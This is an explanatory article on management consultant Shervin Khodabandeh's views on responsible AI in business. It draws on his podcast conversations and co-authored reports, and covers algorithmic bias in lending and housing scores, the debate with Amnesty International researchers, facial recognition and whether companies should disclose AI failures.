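# Shervin Khodabandeh on responsible AI in business

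## Who Khodabandeh is and where the views are recorded

Shervin Khodabandeh is a management consultant who specialises in artificial intelligence. He is a managing director and senior partner at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where he helps lead the AI business in North America. Until June 2025 he co-hosted *Me, Myself, and AI*, a podcast on AI in business, with Sam Ransbotham, a professor of analytics at Boston College. On the podcast, in a TED talk and in co-authored articles and reports, Khodabandeh has discussed bias, openness, accountability and profit in companies that use AI. Most of these topics fall under what people in business call "responsible AI".

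### Responsible AI at a lender

Responsible AI means the principles, policies, tools and processes an organisation uses to try to keep its AI systems from doing harm and in line with its values. For example, a bank that lends to households might train a program on twenty years of old loans to find which features of applicants were associated with repayment. The program scores each new applicant, and the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off. The program can't hurt any applicant while it is only on a developer's machine. Once loan officers act on its scores, the bank has deployed it. Deployment means using an AI system in real decisions or services, as distinct from building it.

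Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency of an AI system to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Suppose a hundred people from the north of a city and a hundred from the south apply for bank loans, and ninety in each group would repay. If the bank's program approves eighty-five northerners and sixty southerners, it is biased against the south. This can happen even if nobody wrote a rule about postcodes. If loan officers twenty years ago were reluctant to lend in the south, the program could have learned the pattern from their old loans. If far fewer southerners would in fact repay, the bank could offer that as a reason for the gap, and the question would be whether it was a good one.

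Transparency means disclosing how an AI system works, where an organisation uses it and where it has failed. The bank could tell a refused applicant that a program scored her and that her short time in her job lowered her score. It could also announce that last spring's version wrongly rejected several hundred people, though that would be much less comfortable.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what an AI system does and put it right. If the bank bought its program from a supplier, the loan officer can blame the score, the bank can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the bank's old data. The refused applicant then has nobody to complain to, even if all of them understand the program well.

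AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks through which an organisation or a state directs how AI is used. In the bank, they determine who approves a new version of the program, who compares approval rates across the city each quarter and who may switch the program off. A state can govern the same program by passing a law that requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

### The consultant

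Khodabandeh trained as a chemical engineer and apparently earned a doctorate in the subject. In *Artificial Intelligence Podcasts With Jennifer Strong*, an MIT Sloan Management Review bonus episode from the winter of 2023–24, he asked whether Ransbotham had "also" done a PhD in it. In late 2024, in the *Review*'s *Sharing AI Mistakes*, Khodabandeh said he had worked in his field for 25 years.

Khodabandeh's title has changed little over the life of the podcast. At the end of the first season, he told listeners that he co-led BCG's AI practice (MIT Sloan Management Review transcript). In the 2025 opening episode of the eleventh season, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 1101*, he was a senior partner and one of the leaders of the firm's AI business. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) describes him most fully, as managing director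 and senior partner, co-leader of the AI business in North America, and a leader in BCG X, the unit that builds software and AI products with clients. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, used the same titles in its article on that report. In June 2026, the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, still listed him as managing director and senior partner on its page for the work by Ransbotham and colleagues.

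Khodabandeh approaches responsible AI from his work with clients and bases his arguments on it. Looking back over some sixty episodes with Strong, an audio journalist, he picked out guests' remarks that had since come true in his experience with clients and colleagues. That experience is probably wide, but outsiders can't inspect it, so his observations from it amount to testimony by someone well placed to know.

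### The podcast

The podcast grew out of a research programme that BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, the business school's management magazine, have run together since 2017. They study AI in companies by surveying executives and interviewing practitioners. Khodabandeh says his part in the research and his acquaintance with Ransbotham began with the 2019 reports. The two had worked together for years when they first met in person, at a World Bank event a couple of weeks before they recorded the conversation with Strong.

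Ransbotham told Strong that the show grew out of research interviews. An interviewee would tell ten good stories, but only one would fit the theme of that year's research. A sentence or two of it would reach the printed report, and the other nine stories went unused. Ransbotham credits Allison Ryder, the producer, with the idea of recording the interviews so that the public could hear the rest. The show began during the pandemic, and Ransbotham calls it "a bit of a COVID baby".

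In the same conversation, Khodabandeh called the format "completely unrehearsed". The hosts research a guest's background but don't send questions in advance. He likes this because people who can talk freely bring out things that a structured interview would miss, and he thought the looseness had helped the hosts as much as the guests. Strong approved because journalists also withhold their questions to get an honest reaction.

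The format makes it harder to establish what Khodabandeh thinks. Many of his remarks are a sentence or two long, made between a guest's answer and the next question, and Ransbotham may well change the subject before Khodabandeh can finish the thought. In the talk with Strong, for example, the hosts were joking about a book they might write, and Khodabandeh brought up the 10/20/70 rule of his firm, BCG, which holds that AI work is 10% algorithms, 20% data and technology, and 70% people and ways of working. He rounded the 70% down and said the title should be *Two-Thirds Human*. He plainly believes something of the kind, but the fraction was part of a joke and shouldn't be quoted as a finding.

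By late 2024, episodes also had a second part in which the hosts discussed the guest's main points between themselves. Khodabandeh's remarks there are somewhat better evidence of his opinions because he is no longer drawing out a guest, though he is still reacting to what someone else chose to talk about. The wording is reliable enough because the magazine publishes transcripts and puts its editors' small insertions in square brackets.

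Khodabandeh no longer hosts MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast *Me, Myself, and AI*. According to the episode notes in the podcast's feed, the last full episode to credit both hosts was an interview with Julian Adams of the charity Stand Up To Cancer, released on 11 June 2025. When the twelfth season began on 16 September, Ransbotham was the only host, and the credits no longer described the show as a collaboration between the magazine and BCG. Khodabandeh and Ransbotham still published a report together in November 2025 and an article in December, so there is no reason to suspect a quarrel. Ransbotham was also the only host, and BCG was still uncredited, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Need for Nuance* in May 2026 and in the episode of 1 June. Khodabandeh's podcast remarks all date from June 2025 or earlier, and they concern AI as companies knew it then.

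### The signed work

The TED talk differs from the podcast as evidence because Khodabandeh speaks alone, from a prepared text and without interruption. The reports and articles are even more deliberate, but Khodabandeh wrote each of the ones below with other people.

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, published in November 2025 by five authors, is about agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to BCG (2025), it was the ninth annual study in the joint series and drew on interviews and a survey of 2,102 executives in 21 industries and 116 countries. Ransbotham and colleagues argue that traditional ways of managing break down when software is both a tool and a worker. A month later, the business magazine Fortune published *Leading the agentic enterprise*, a commentary by Candelon, Das and colleagues (2025), with Khodabandeh listed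 fourth in the byline. In August 2026, it was still the newest of six such commentaries on Fortune's *Shervin Khodabandeh* page.

| Date | Title | Signed with |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | *China's response to COVID showed the world...* (on making good use of AI) | François Candelon, Matthieu Gombeaud |
| November 2022 | *A.I. empowers employees, not just companies* | Candelon, Remi Lanne |
| August 2023 | *How A.I. can transform your company's performance—and measure it better* | Candelon, Michael Chu, Gaurav Jha, David Kiron, Michael Schrage |
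| November 2023 | *How AI-enabled KPIs can help leaders align their companies—and get better results* | Candelon, Chu, Jha, Kiron, Schrage |
| December 2024 | *How to make the most of AI for your organizational learning* | Candelon, Chu, Kiron, Namrata Rajagopal, Ransbotham, Leonid Zhukov |
| November 2025 | *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (report) | Ransbotham, Kiron, Sesh Iyer, Amartya Das |
| December 2025 | *Leading the agentic enterprise* | Candelon, Das, Iyer, Ransbotham |

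Fortune lists the co-authors alphabetically every time, so Khodabandeh's place in a byline doesn't show how much of the piece he wrote. As a co-author, he is committed to its argument, but he may not have written a given sentence.

The titles are about performance, measurement (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the figures managers use to judge results), learning and the management of agents. None mentions bias, ethics or responsibility. Much of the evidence for Khodabandeh's views on those subjects therefore has to come from the unrehearsed conversations, while on business value there is also more considered writing.

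### Whose views they are

Khodabandeh is easily given too much credit for jointly written work. BCG's *Leading the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) announced the December commentary to the firm's readers and quoted from it, but named only Iyer and Khodabandeh, introducing the quotation with "they write". It omitted the other three authors, Candelon, Das and Ransbotham. Someone repeating the quotation carelessly could attribute it to Khodabandeh alone.

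Khodabandeh's questions to guests also don't necessarily express his own views. In the late 2024 episode, Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, was describing research on when AI in the workplace is beneficial, and Khodabandeh interrupted to ask, "Beneficial to who?" The question may reflect a conviction of his, but interviewers ask such questions for many reasons, including to help a guest make a point more clearly. Finlay answered that she meant the workers, but her answer doesn't show what Khodabandeh thinks.

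Readers could also mistake BCG's position on responsible AI for Khodabandeh's. The firm's leading voice on the subject is Steven Mills, its chief AI ethics officer. Mills co-wrote the joint 2022 report on responsible AI, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022). Khodabandeh is not listed among its authors or its many contributors. In June 2026, BCG's *Global Leadership* page still listed Mills among its featured experts on AI. Khodabandeh may agree with everything Mills has published on the subject, but sharing an employer isn't enough to show that he does.

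The employer also matters because BCG earns money from this subject. Renieris and colleagues write that Mills's job includes guiding clients as they design and run their own responsible AI programmes. BCG's podcast page has an advertisement for BCG X below the episodes, with an invitation to explore related services. The guests on that page come from companies such as SAP, Lenovo, CVS Health and Heineken, and BCG X advertises for partners among the world's largest organisations. Christoph Schweizer, BCG's chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal (2026) that the aim was to change clients' profits and the way their people work, not merely to increase consumption of tokens, the units of text by which AI suppliers meter usage.

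If 70% of the work lies in people and organisation, as the 10/20/70 rule holds, most of the work is of the kind that management consultants sell. The rule may still be right, since consultants could have learned it by watching sound software fail in companies that had changed nothing else. But BCG and its senior partners have a commercial interest in the rule, and in any claim that responsible AI pays for itself, because BCG sells both AI projects and the programmes to keep them responsible. Claims like these need support from people who don't sell such services. Few clients hire a consultant to publicise their failures, so commercial interest is a less likely explanation for Khodabandeh's plea to Finlay that companies should share what isn't working.

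## Bias and fairness: can AI correct unfair decisions?

In three interviews in 2021, Khodabandeh raised the idea that AI can expose or reduce unfairness in human decisions as well as cause it. In 2023 he defended the idea against two researchers from Amnesty International, who thought it missed the main problem.

### The idea in 2021

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing a Better Future* (2021) was an interview with JoAnn Stonier, then chief data officer of the payments company Mastercard. BCG's transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Khodabandeh was probably the one who said he was excited about using AI to prevent bias and asked Stonier about using it to uncover bias. Stonier replied that this was hard and talked mostly about bias in data. Her example was the American voter rolls of 1910, a valid record that leaves out women and people of colour. Analysts can still use the rolls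 for suitable questions if they remember who is missing. Otherwise, they will train a program on data that includes hardly any women.

Khodabandeh said that people had thought of data as neutral twenty years earlier, and that Stonier was asking them to think about why and how they used it. In the hosts' discussion afterwards, one host, again probably Khodabandeh, praised her for seeing AI as a way "to uncover hidden bias". But Stonier had not given an example of Mastercard doing this.

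Khodabandeh expanded the example in the last episode of that season, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Starting Now On Technology Ethics*. He told the guest, Elizabeth Renieris, that Mastercard was using AI to understand unconscious or unintended biases that its employees might have. Renieris directed a technology ethics lab at the University of Notre Dame and later co-wrote the 2022 report on responsible AI. Mastercard may well have done this, but Stonier hadn't said so in the earlier interview, so the example is weak evidence that the idea works.

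Just before that, Khodabandeh had warned Renieris that a misstep with AI has very long-term consequences "because the algorithms keep getting embedded and they multiply". By the time a company notices, swapping in a different algorithm may not be enough. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he or she sees, but a bank can run a bad program in every branch and feed its scores into other systems. Both the hope and the worry come from how widely companies use a program, since a correction can spread as far as a mistake if somebody notices the mistake and can still fix it.

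Renieris was cautious about this hope. She said people use "AI" for so many things that they can easily lose sight of the context: "We can say, 'We have a better outcome,' but relative to what?" She also wanted to know what the trade-offs were and how a tool affected the system around it, and she thought it was too soon to declare victory. Her question is a good one because a bank's program might do better than its present loan officers but not better than well-trained officers or a short written rule. Khodabandeh agreed that the details mattered, then asked what executives should do.

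Later that year he raised the idea with Paula Goldman, chief ethical and humane use officer at the software company Salesforce, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology as a Force for Good*. He said there was clearly a case for making sure that AI didn't do "something crazy", and asked whether AI could also make sure that humans didn't. He was probably inviting agreement, since he had already told Renieris that AI could help people be more ethical. Goldman agreed, saying that people who decide on loans and jobs are also prone to bias, and that AI could open up opportunities if companies combined it with human judgment and appropriate guardrails.

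Goldman then described such a guardrail. If a Salesforce customer building a model leaves out race to avoid bias but keeps ZIP code, the software warns that ZIP code can be highly correlated with race. In a segregated city, a model can treat racial groups differently based on addresses alone. This is a modest but real example of software catching something a person overlooked, though the fault it catches is in another piece of software.

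Khodabandeh didn't press the idea in *The Collaboration Muscle*, an MIT Sloan Management Review interview with Ya Xu, LinkedIn's head of data. When he asked what worried Xu about AI, Xu said that identifying AI systems' biases was very challenging, and he replied, "Very well said." Xu had mentioned earlier that LinkedIn's data can show whether men and women change jobs or advance at different rates. No single employer could see such a pattern, so this would have been a better example for Khodabandeh than Mastercard. But a difference in rates can have many causes, not all of them unfair.

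### The argument step by step

Khodabandeh has only sketched his argument in conversation. Spelled out, it needs something like these premises:

1. People who decide on loans, jobs or housing are often biased, and often don't know it.
2. Their decisions leave records, in which a program can find patterns that the people deciding couldn't see.
3. The organisation can tell which of these patterns are unfair.
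4. Once it knows, it will change its decisions.
5. The program won't do as much new harm as it prevents.

If all five hold, AI can make an organisation's decisions fairer than they would otherwise be. The first two seem fairly safe to assume. Whether an organisation can recognise an unfair pattern depends on its data, as the lending example below shows. Its aims then determine whether it will act on what it finds, and Amnesty's researchers concentrated on those aims.

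Khodabandeh's own warning about multiplying mistakes counts against the last premise, as does some psychology. Many people assume that AI is less biased than humans and may trust its output for that reason, according to an interview in Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases*. In Salesforce's *Debiasing AI*, Kathy Baxter, a colleague of Goldman's, worries about "moral de-skilling", in which people hand over decisions because they see themselves as terribly biased and AI as neutral. An executive who hears that AI corrects human bias could easily conclude that AI is neutral.

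### A lending example

All the figures in this example are invented. A bank's loan officers consider 1,000 applicants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south. The two groups are equally creditworthy. Each has 400 strong applicants, of whom 90% would repay, and 600 weaker ones, of whom 60% would. The officers approve all the strong applicants and 200 weaker northerners, all of whom have accounts at the bank's old northern branch. They turn down every weaker southerner.

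| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| Approved and repaid | 480 of 600 (80%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 240 of 400 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |

The bank now trains a program to predict which applicants its officers would approve. The program learns to approve strong applicants, and weaker ones if they have an account at the northern branch. Of 2,000 similar applicants, it again approves 60% of the northerners and 40% of the southerners. Deleting the postcode makes no difference, because the branch account gives the same information, much as ZIP code can stand in for race. Testing the program on old decisions that the developers had held back wouldn't expose the problem either, because the officers made those decisions with the same bias and the program would match them almost perfectly.

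A spreadsheet is enough to find the gap between the 60% and 40% approval rates. AI could help by finding, among hundreds of fields, that the branch account got weaker applicants approved. The officers could still say that southerners were worse risks. The bank's repayment records cast some doubt on this, since 90% of its southern borrowers repaid and only 80% of its northern ones, as one would expect if southerners had to meet a higher standard. But the bank has no repayment records for people it refused, so its data would look the same even if all 600 refused southerners would have defaulted.

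To settle the matter, the bank needs repayment data that doesn't depend on its officers' choices. It could lend to 100 randomly chosen refused applicants from each side of the city. About 60 in each group would repay, so the refused southerners would be about as good a risk as the 200 weaker northerners whom the officers approved, of whom 120 repaid. But the experiment would produce about 80 bad loans, which is a reason for a bank not to try it. Records from other lenders would be cheaper, but they would cover only refused applicants who found a loan elsewhere.

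With the new data, the bank could train a program to predict repayment instead of its officers' approval. The branch account would turn out to be irrelevant. If the bank still wanted to make 1,000 loans, it could approve all 800 strong applicants and 100 weaker ones from each side, or 50% of each group. It would expect 840 borrowers to repay, the same number as before.

Khodabandeh's idea works in this case, and the answer to Renieris's question is that the result is fairer than what the officers did, with no loss in repayments beyond the cost of the experiment. But the example makes this easy by assuming that the groups are equally creditworthy. If southerners really did repay less often, better data would confirm it, and the bank would still have to decide whether that justified the gap. Mastercard's *AI and Diversity, Equity, Inclusion* mentions the company's support for a centre at Howard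 University that works on racial bias in AI credit approval.

American courts have a similar difficulty with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a crime while awaiting trial. Its supporters say that statistical predictions have helped courts make better bail decisions than people made alone, according to Emory University's *Mitigating Bias in AI*. Critics say that it predicts better for some racial groups than for others, and both claims could be true. A court can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, just as the bank can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid.

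### The debate with Amnesty International

Damini Satija and Matt Mahmoudi worked at Amnesty Tech, the part of Amnesty International that deals with technology and human rights. Satija ran a team that investigated automation in welfare and other public services, and Mahmoudi studied police use of facial recognition. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Protecting Society From AI Harms* (2023) is their conversation with the hosts. It filled two episodes, the second due out on 13 September.

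In MIT Sloan Management Review's first episode with the pair, Satija warned that people who ask what is wrong with the AI can fall into the trap of expecting a technical fix. As an example, Satija described a tool for allocating public housing in San Francisco. According to Satija, its developers wanted to help social workers have better-informed conversations with people who needed housing, but the social workers treated its output as a yes or a no.

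Khodabandeh accepted that people often cause harm without intending to, perhaps for lack of training. But he challenged Satija's conclusion, asking "why wouldn't part of the fix, at least, be technological?" Satija granted that there are ways to remove bias from tools, but argued that this wasn't enough, because an agency can still use an unbiased tool to discriminate. These tools also need a great deal of data about people, which raises worries about surveillance. And a family that loses its benefits may be unable to pay the rent or buy food, and withdrawing the algorithm later won't undo that.

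Mahmoudi went further and called the code "somewhat irrelevant" compared with what a system does in the world. This is surely too strong. If a program scores southerners too low, changing the code changes what happens to them. But Satija's point about discriminatory use still holds. An immigration office hostile to immigrants could use an unbiased program to carry out a harsh policy faster.

Khodabandeh said he hadn't meant that technology should fix the problem it had created. He conceded that when powerful institutions use AI, the actor, the motive and the use take "far more precedence" over a technological fix. But AI wasn't going away, and he thought developers should learn from the faults Amnesty found. For the housing tool, he suggested safeguards, prompts or extra data that would make it "almost impossible" for a person to rely on the program's choice.

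Engineers could build software that hides its score until the social worker has written down an opinion. The Emory article describes a method that flags decisions better left to a human. Both approaches rely on the human doing a good job, and Satija's social workers were already the human check on the tool. In an article on generative AI listed by BCG, Khodabandeh's colleagues Steven Mills, Noah Broestl and Anne Kleppe argue that having people review the output isn't as straightforward as executives think.

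Satija answered that the most important safeguard comes earlier, when an agency asks whether it needs to automate at all. Satija said that policymakers, technology companies and funders decide which problems AI should solve, while the Black and Brown communities that often suffer the harm go unheard. Khodabandeh replied, "Very well said." He had given Renieris and Xu the same reply, so it may have been only courtesy.

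Ransbotham pushed back. His mother had been a social worker in foster care, a badly understaffed field, and he still found it appealing that an imperfect tool might improve on what social workers could manage alone. Mahmoudi replied that in a case studied by the writer Virginia Eubanks, the state spent more on propping up a failed technology than it would have cost to hire enough social workers. If so, Ransbotham's comparison left out the best alternative, which was to hire more staff.

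### What happened in San Francisco

Satija didn't name a source for the housing story but was probably referring to coordinated entry, the questionnaire and scoring system that San Francisco introduced in 2018. The city wanted a consistent and streamlined way for homeless people to get housing and other help, according to the San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing's *SF CE Evaluation Report* (2022).

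For *San Francisco Rations Housing by Scoring Homeless People's Trauma*, reporters from ProPublica and the San Francisco Public Press obtained the questions and scoring algorithm used in coordinated entry, the city's system for allocating housing to homeless people. Coordinated entry replaced a first-come, first-served system and was supposed to be more objective, by identifying the most vulnerable people and giving them the limited housing. Tabitha Davis, a 23-year-old applicant, had just lost twins in childbirth and, as a result, her place in housing for families. A few weeks later she learned that her score was too low for permanent supportive housing.

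If Satija meant this tool, the story needs correcting. The city designed the score to ration housing, so social workers who treated it as a yes or no were using it much as intended. Khodabandeh's safeguards against over-reliance would then address the wrong problem. Changing the questionnaire might help more, since some of the frontline workers, academics and homeless people the reporters consulted objected to its wording or found the scoring inequitable.

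The Los Angeles case better supports a technical fix. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People* (2023) analysed scores from a similar survey and found that Black and Latino people got lower priority. Officials could change the questions or the weights. But equal scores wouldn't guarantee equal access to housing, because some buildings take only veterans over 55, for example, and case managers can press for a particular client.

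Even when officials want to fix a tool, it can take years. The Frisc's *SF Pledged in 2022 to Fix How It Houses Homeless Folks* found that San Francisco was discussing an overhaul within three years of introducing coordinated entry, but that many of the changes were still unfinished under a new mayor. This supports Khodabandeh's remark that embedded algorithms are hard to replace, although here the proposals had spent years in committees. A better score also wouldn't create more homes. The Frisc's *What's Behind the Slow Overhaul of How SF Moves Homeless People* points out that scarcity forces the city to set priorities. Without scoring, the city would have to go back to a queue or rely on somebody's judgment, which can also be unfair. Satija was right to ask whether to automate, but the answer depends on which alternative would replace the score.

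### Facial recognition without mistakes

In MIT Sloan Management Review's second episode with the Amnesty researchers, Khodabandeh said he "fully" believed that technology was part of the solution. He asked whether Mahmoudi would still object to facial recognition if, in ten or twenty years, it was better than people at telling faces apart and never made a mistake.

Mahmoudi said, "That's terrifying." He had already told the hosts about Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. New York police used facial recognition to identify Ingram from a protest, then came to his home without a warrant and, by Mahmoudi's account, harassed him for four hours. The software had identified him correctly. Mahmoudi also cited data showing that more than 90% of the people police stopped and frisked were Black or Brown, and said that most stops led to no arrest. Software that made no errors would let the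 police single out the same people on a much larger scale.

Khodabandeh conceded the point, saying "I think you're right," and added that one can't separate the technology from its user, the imbalance of power and the possibility of corruption.

Engineers can still measure and reduce some kinds of bias. Goldman had mentioned research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showing that facial recognition was less accurate on darker-skinned people. Sony has since released a public benchmark for measuring such errors, which Ransbotham discussed with Sony's head of AI governance in MIT Sloan Management Review's *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026). But better software helps only if the people using it want a fair result, or at least don't mind one. The bank in the lending example could treat southerners fairly without losing any repayments. A police force that wanted to keep track of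 protesters would have to stop doing so, and more accurate software would make it more reluctant to stop.

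## Transparency: understanding AI and admitting its mistakes

When Khodabandeh calls for transparency, he sometimes means that people inside a company should understand its AI, and sometimes that the company should tell outsiders when the AI fails. A company can do one without the other. For example, a bank could train every loan officer to understand its AI but not disclose that the AI had wrongly refused loans, or it could disclose the refusals without anyone at the bank knowing what caused them.

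### Training before governance

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former human rights barrister, led the World Economic Forum's work on AI when she appeared in the first-season finale of MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast. Khodabandeh asked her how much of the difficulty of governing AI came from a lack of education. As part of the question, he said, with an introductory "I guess," that "you can't really manage or govern that which you don't really quite understand," and asked whether understanding was most of the challenge.

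Firth-Butterfield said yes, and added that a company also needs other things, such as organisational change and careful thought about a product from the first idea to its release and perhaps beyond. Her team had surveyed board members and found that they didn't understand AI very well. It then built an online tool to teach directors the basics and suggest questions to ask, for instance on a risk committee.

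Khodabandeh replied more firmly that if understanding falls too far behind, the technology becomes a black box with a huge "activation energy", the chemist's term for the energy needed to start a reaction. He recalled that earlier guests from Humana and H&M had stressed training for almost everybody, and he thought Porsche had trained its whole technology organisation. He said companies should treat such training as critical, "almost first steps, before getting too far ahead".

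Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. Regulators have approved medicines without anyone fully understanding how they worked, because trials showed what they did. A bank's board could likewise order a quarterly comparison of approval rates across the city, and suspend the program if the gap widened, without knowing how the program calculates a score. But the directors would only ask for the comparison if they knew such gaps could occur. Khodabandeh seems to have had this practical knowledge in mind. He said Porsche's course covered what AI could do right and wrong, and Firth-Butterfield agreed that employees needn't master the maths.

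Porsche's course was also meant to show engineers how AI "could be your friend". A company that wants quick results will be tempted to win employees over without teaching them to spot faults. Firth-Butterfield worried about excessive trust as well as fear, and mentioned judges who had relied too heavily on software in criminal sentencing. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* advises firms to teach employees how AI works and why it sometimes errs, so that trust doesn't collapse after a mistake. That is good advice if the system deserves the trust, but a loan officer who has learned to expect occasional errors may dismiss the one that would have revealed a bias.

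### What an ingredient list can't explain

In the 2021 interview with Renieris, Khodabandeh again discussed users' ignorance of how AI works. Ransbotham had just compared AI with food, which American companies sold with little scrutiny until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the meat industry. Khodabandeh said that even very senior, highly educated users may not know how an algorithm produces its outputs or what its hundreds or thousands of features (the pieces of information it uses) do. He likened the features to ingredients in food, "where we had no idea some things were bad for us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's transcript.

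The comparison shows that people can use a product every day without learning what is harmful in it, and that a list of ingredients is of limited use until someone has studied their effects. Shoppers who read "partially hydrogenated oil" on a packet had no reason to worry before researchers linked trans fats to heart disease. Similarly, a bank that finds "account at the northern branch" among its program's inputs won't know whether that input is harmful until someone compares approvals across the city.

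Even a complete list of inputs doesn't explain a particular decision, because the result also depends on how the program combines them. Suppose two programs score applicants on years in their current job and whether they have a branch account, and both refuse anyone who scores below 60. Both start at 40, but the first adds 5 points for each year and 10 for the account, while the second adds 10 for each year and 5 for the account. An applicant with two years in her job and no account scores 50 on the first program, which refuses her, and 60 on the second, which approves her.

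If the program has only two inputs, the bank can print the formula. With thousands, the effect of one often depends on the values of many others, and reading the formula no longer helps much. Engineers can change one input at a time and see when the decision flips. They might find that the applicant would have got her loan with two more years in her job. This is useful to her, but it doesn't tell her why the program gives so much weight to those years or whether it should.

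Renieris drew a different lesson from food. Governments issued dietary guidelines before they had perfect knowledge, got some of them wrong and revised them, and she wanted the same approach to AI. Khodabandeh agreed, which is somewhat inconsistent with his suggestion to Firth-Butterfield that understanding has to come before governance. Governing first seems better for a bank that already uses its program, since the bank can start checking approval rates now and learn the causes of any gap later.

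She also said a company had no incentive to audit its algorithms and then be open about the result, even if it might privately want the audit.

### Botched orders

In the late 2024 conversation with Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI, Ransbotham remarked that AI researchers share their algorithms widely but that openness also depends on data. Khodabandeh said that what mattered was "openness on deployment", including "where it is messing things up". He wanted companies to be open about the data they feed in, the decisions they make and the part people play, as well as the algorithm.

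He complained that throughout his career, accounts of a technology had usually come from its developers or supporters, who presented every product as better than the last. This, he said, provoked an equally one-sided reaction from people trying to restrain the technology. He said that AI systems make mistakes, and "if you're not hearing about it, it's because somebody's hiding ...".

His example was a company whose popular YouTube videos show how it got customers' orders wrong, who made the mistakes and how it corrected them. He didn't name the company or say that AI was involved in the orders. In the discussion after the interview, he concluded that "it doesn't matter the mistakes you make; it matters how you correct them". That may be true of a parcel, which the company can send again, but not of Satija's example of a family that loses its benefits. A company that films its own mistakes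 also chooses which ones to film, and will probably prefer those that ended well.

Khodabandeh also gave "open source" an unusual meaning. The term normally refers to software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. He thought AI had come so far mainly because of this openness, and that developers should extend it to lessons from failed deployments. Earlier in 2024, Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, had argued on the podcast that open-source AI lets outsiders scrutinise systems and fix faults faster. In MIT Sloan Management Review's transcript of that episode, Khodabandeh asks Surman about the foundation, its partners and its next report, but gives no opinion of his own.

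Companies have become more willing to disclose AI's risks than its failures. In *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, Vien (2025) reported that nearly three quarters of these large American companies had called AI a material risk in their annual filings, and that their main worry was damage to their reputations. Disclosure is worse worldwide. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 large companies for 24 specific risks and estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledged none of them.

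Admitting that something has already gone wrong is much rarer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies reported 33 of the incidents, or under 2%, in their filings, though some may have admitted to incidents elsewhere. The filings were also less informative about deployment, where Khodabandeh most wanted openness. They had already warned of the type of risk involved in 58% of incidents where the company had supplied the AI system, compared with 24% where it had only deployed someone else's.

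### Does admitting a mistake raise trust?

Khodabandeh told Finlay, without offering evidence, that if many of the larger companies said "we made a mistake" and explained the fix, they would demystify AI, increase public trust and make room for a real dialogue between its supporters and its critics.

A company that admits its mistakes might suffer for it while its rivals benefit. Suppose a bank announces that its program favoured customers of one branch. Refused applicants sue, newspapers run the story, and every other bank in the city checks its own program for the same fault and quietly fixes it. Each bank would be better off if all of them shared their mistakes, but each does best by staying silent while the others talk. Khodabandeh seems to have seen part of this problem, since he wanted several big companies to speak up "so that they're not the only one", but he didn't say how to get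 them to start.

If confession won enough trust, it might benefit even a company acting alone. Psychologists call confessing before someone else reveals the offence "stealing thunder". *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research in which people judged wrongdoers more favourably if they confessed first than if others exposed them. In one of the paper's own experiments, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some students learned of the donation from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions he also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the problem. When the researchers pooled six experiments, they found that these explanations made wrongdoers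 seem more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert.

This lends some support to Khodabandeh's claim that admitting mistakes wins trust, at least if companies resemble politicians and doctors, the wrongdoers in these experiments. But this research usually compares confessing with getting caught, and a company that stays silent may never be caught. Suppose exposure would lower public trust in the bank by 10 points, confession would lower it by 6, and a well-kept secret would leave it unchanged. Confessing then does less damage on average only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. The bank can't estimate that chance from the incident databases, because they rely largely on press coverage and miss incidents that stayed hidden.

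Disclosing the use of AI, a milder disclosure than admitting its failures, also reduced trust in 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, which *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, didn't prevent the loss, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. As with failures, people kept the most trust when they stayed silent and weren't found out.

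AI failures may also damage trust in uninvolved companies. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which an AI system's error lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a comparable human error lowered their opinion of other humans, apparently because people thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, also warns that one failure can reduce trust in other systems, and adds that people blame a company more if it has overstated what its AI can do. So if many companies admitted their AI's mistakes, trust in AI could fall at first, and companies have a reason to discourage others from being the first to admit them.

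The best evidence for Khodabandeh concerns correcting AI's mistakes. If people distrust AI because they think it can't learn, a company should show them that it has learned. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises never fully restored trust after repeated failures, while a demonstrated improvement raised trust above its original level. Customers can see when the right parcel has arrived, but a refused borrower can't see that the bank has retrained its program, so the bank would need to publish the new approval rates or let an outsider check them.

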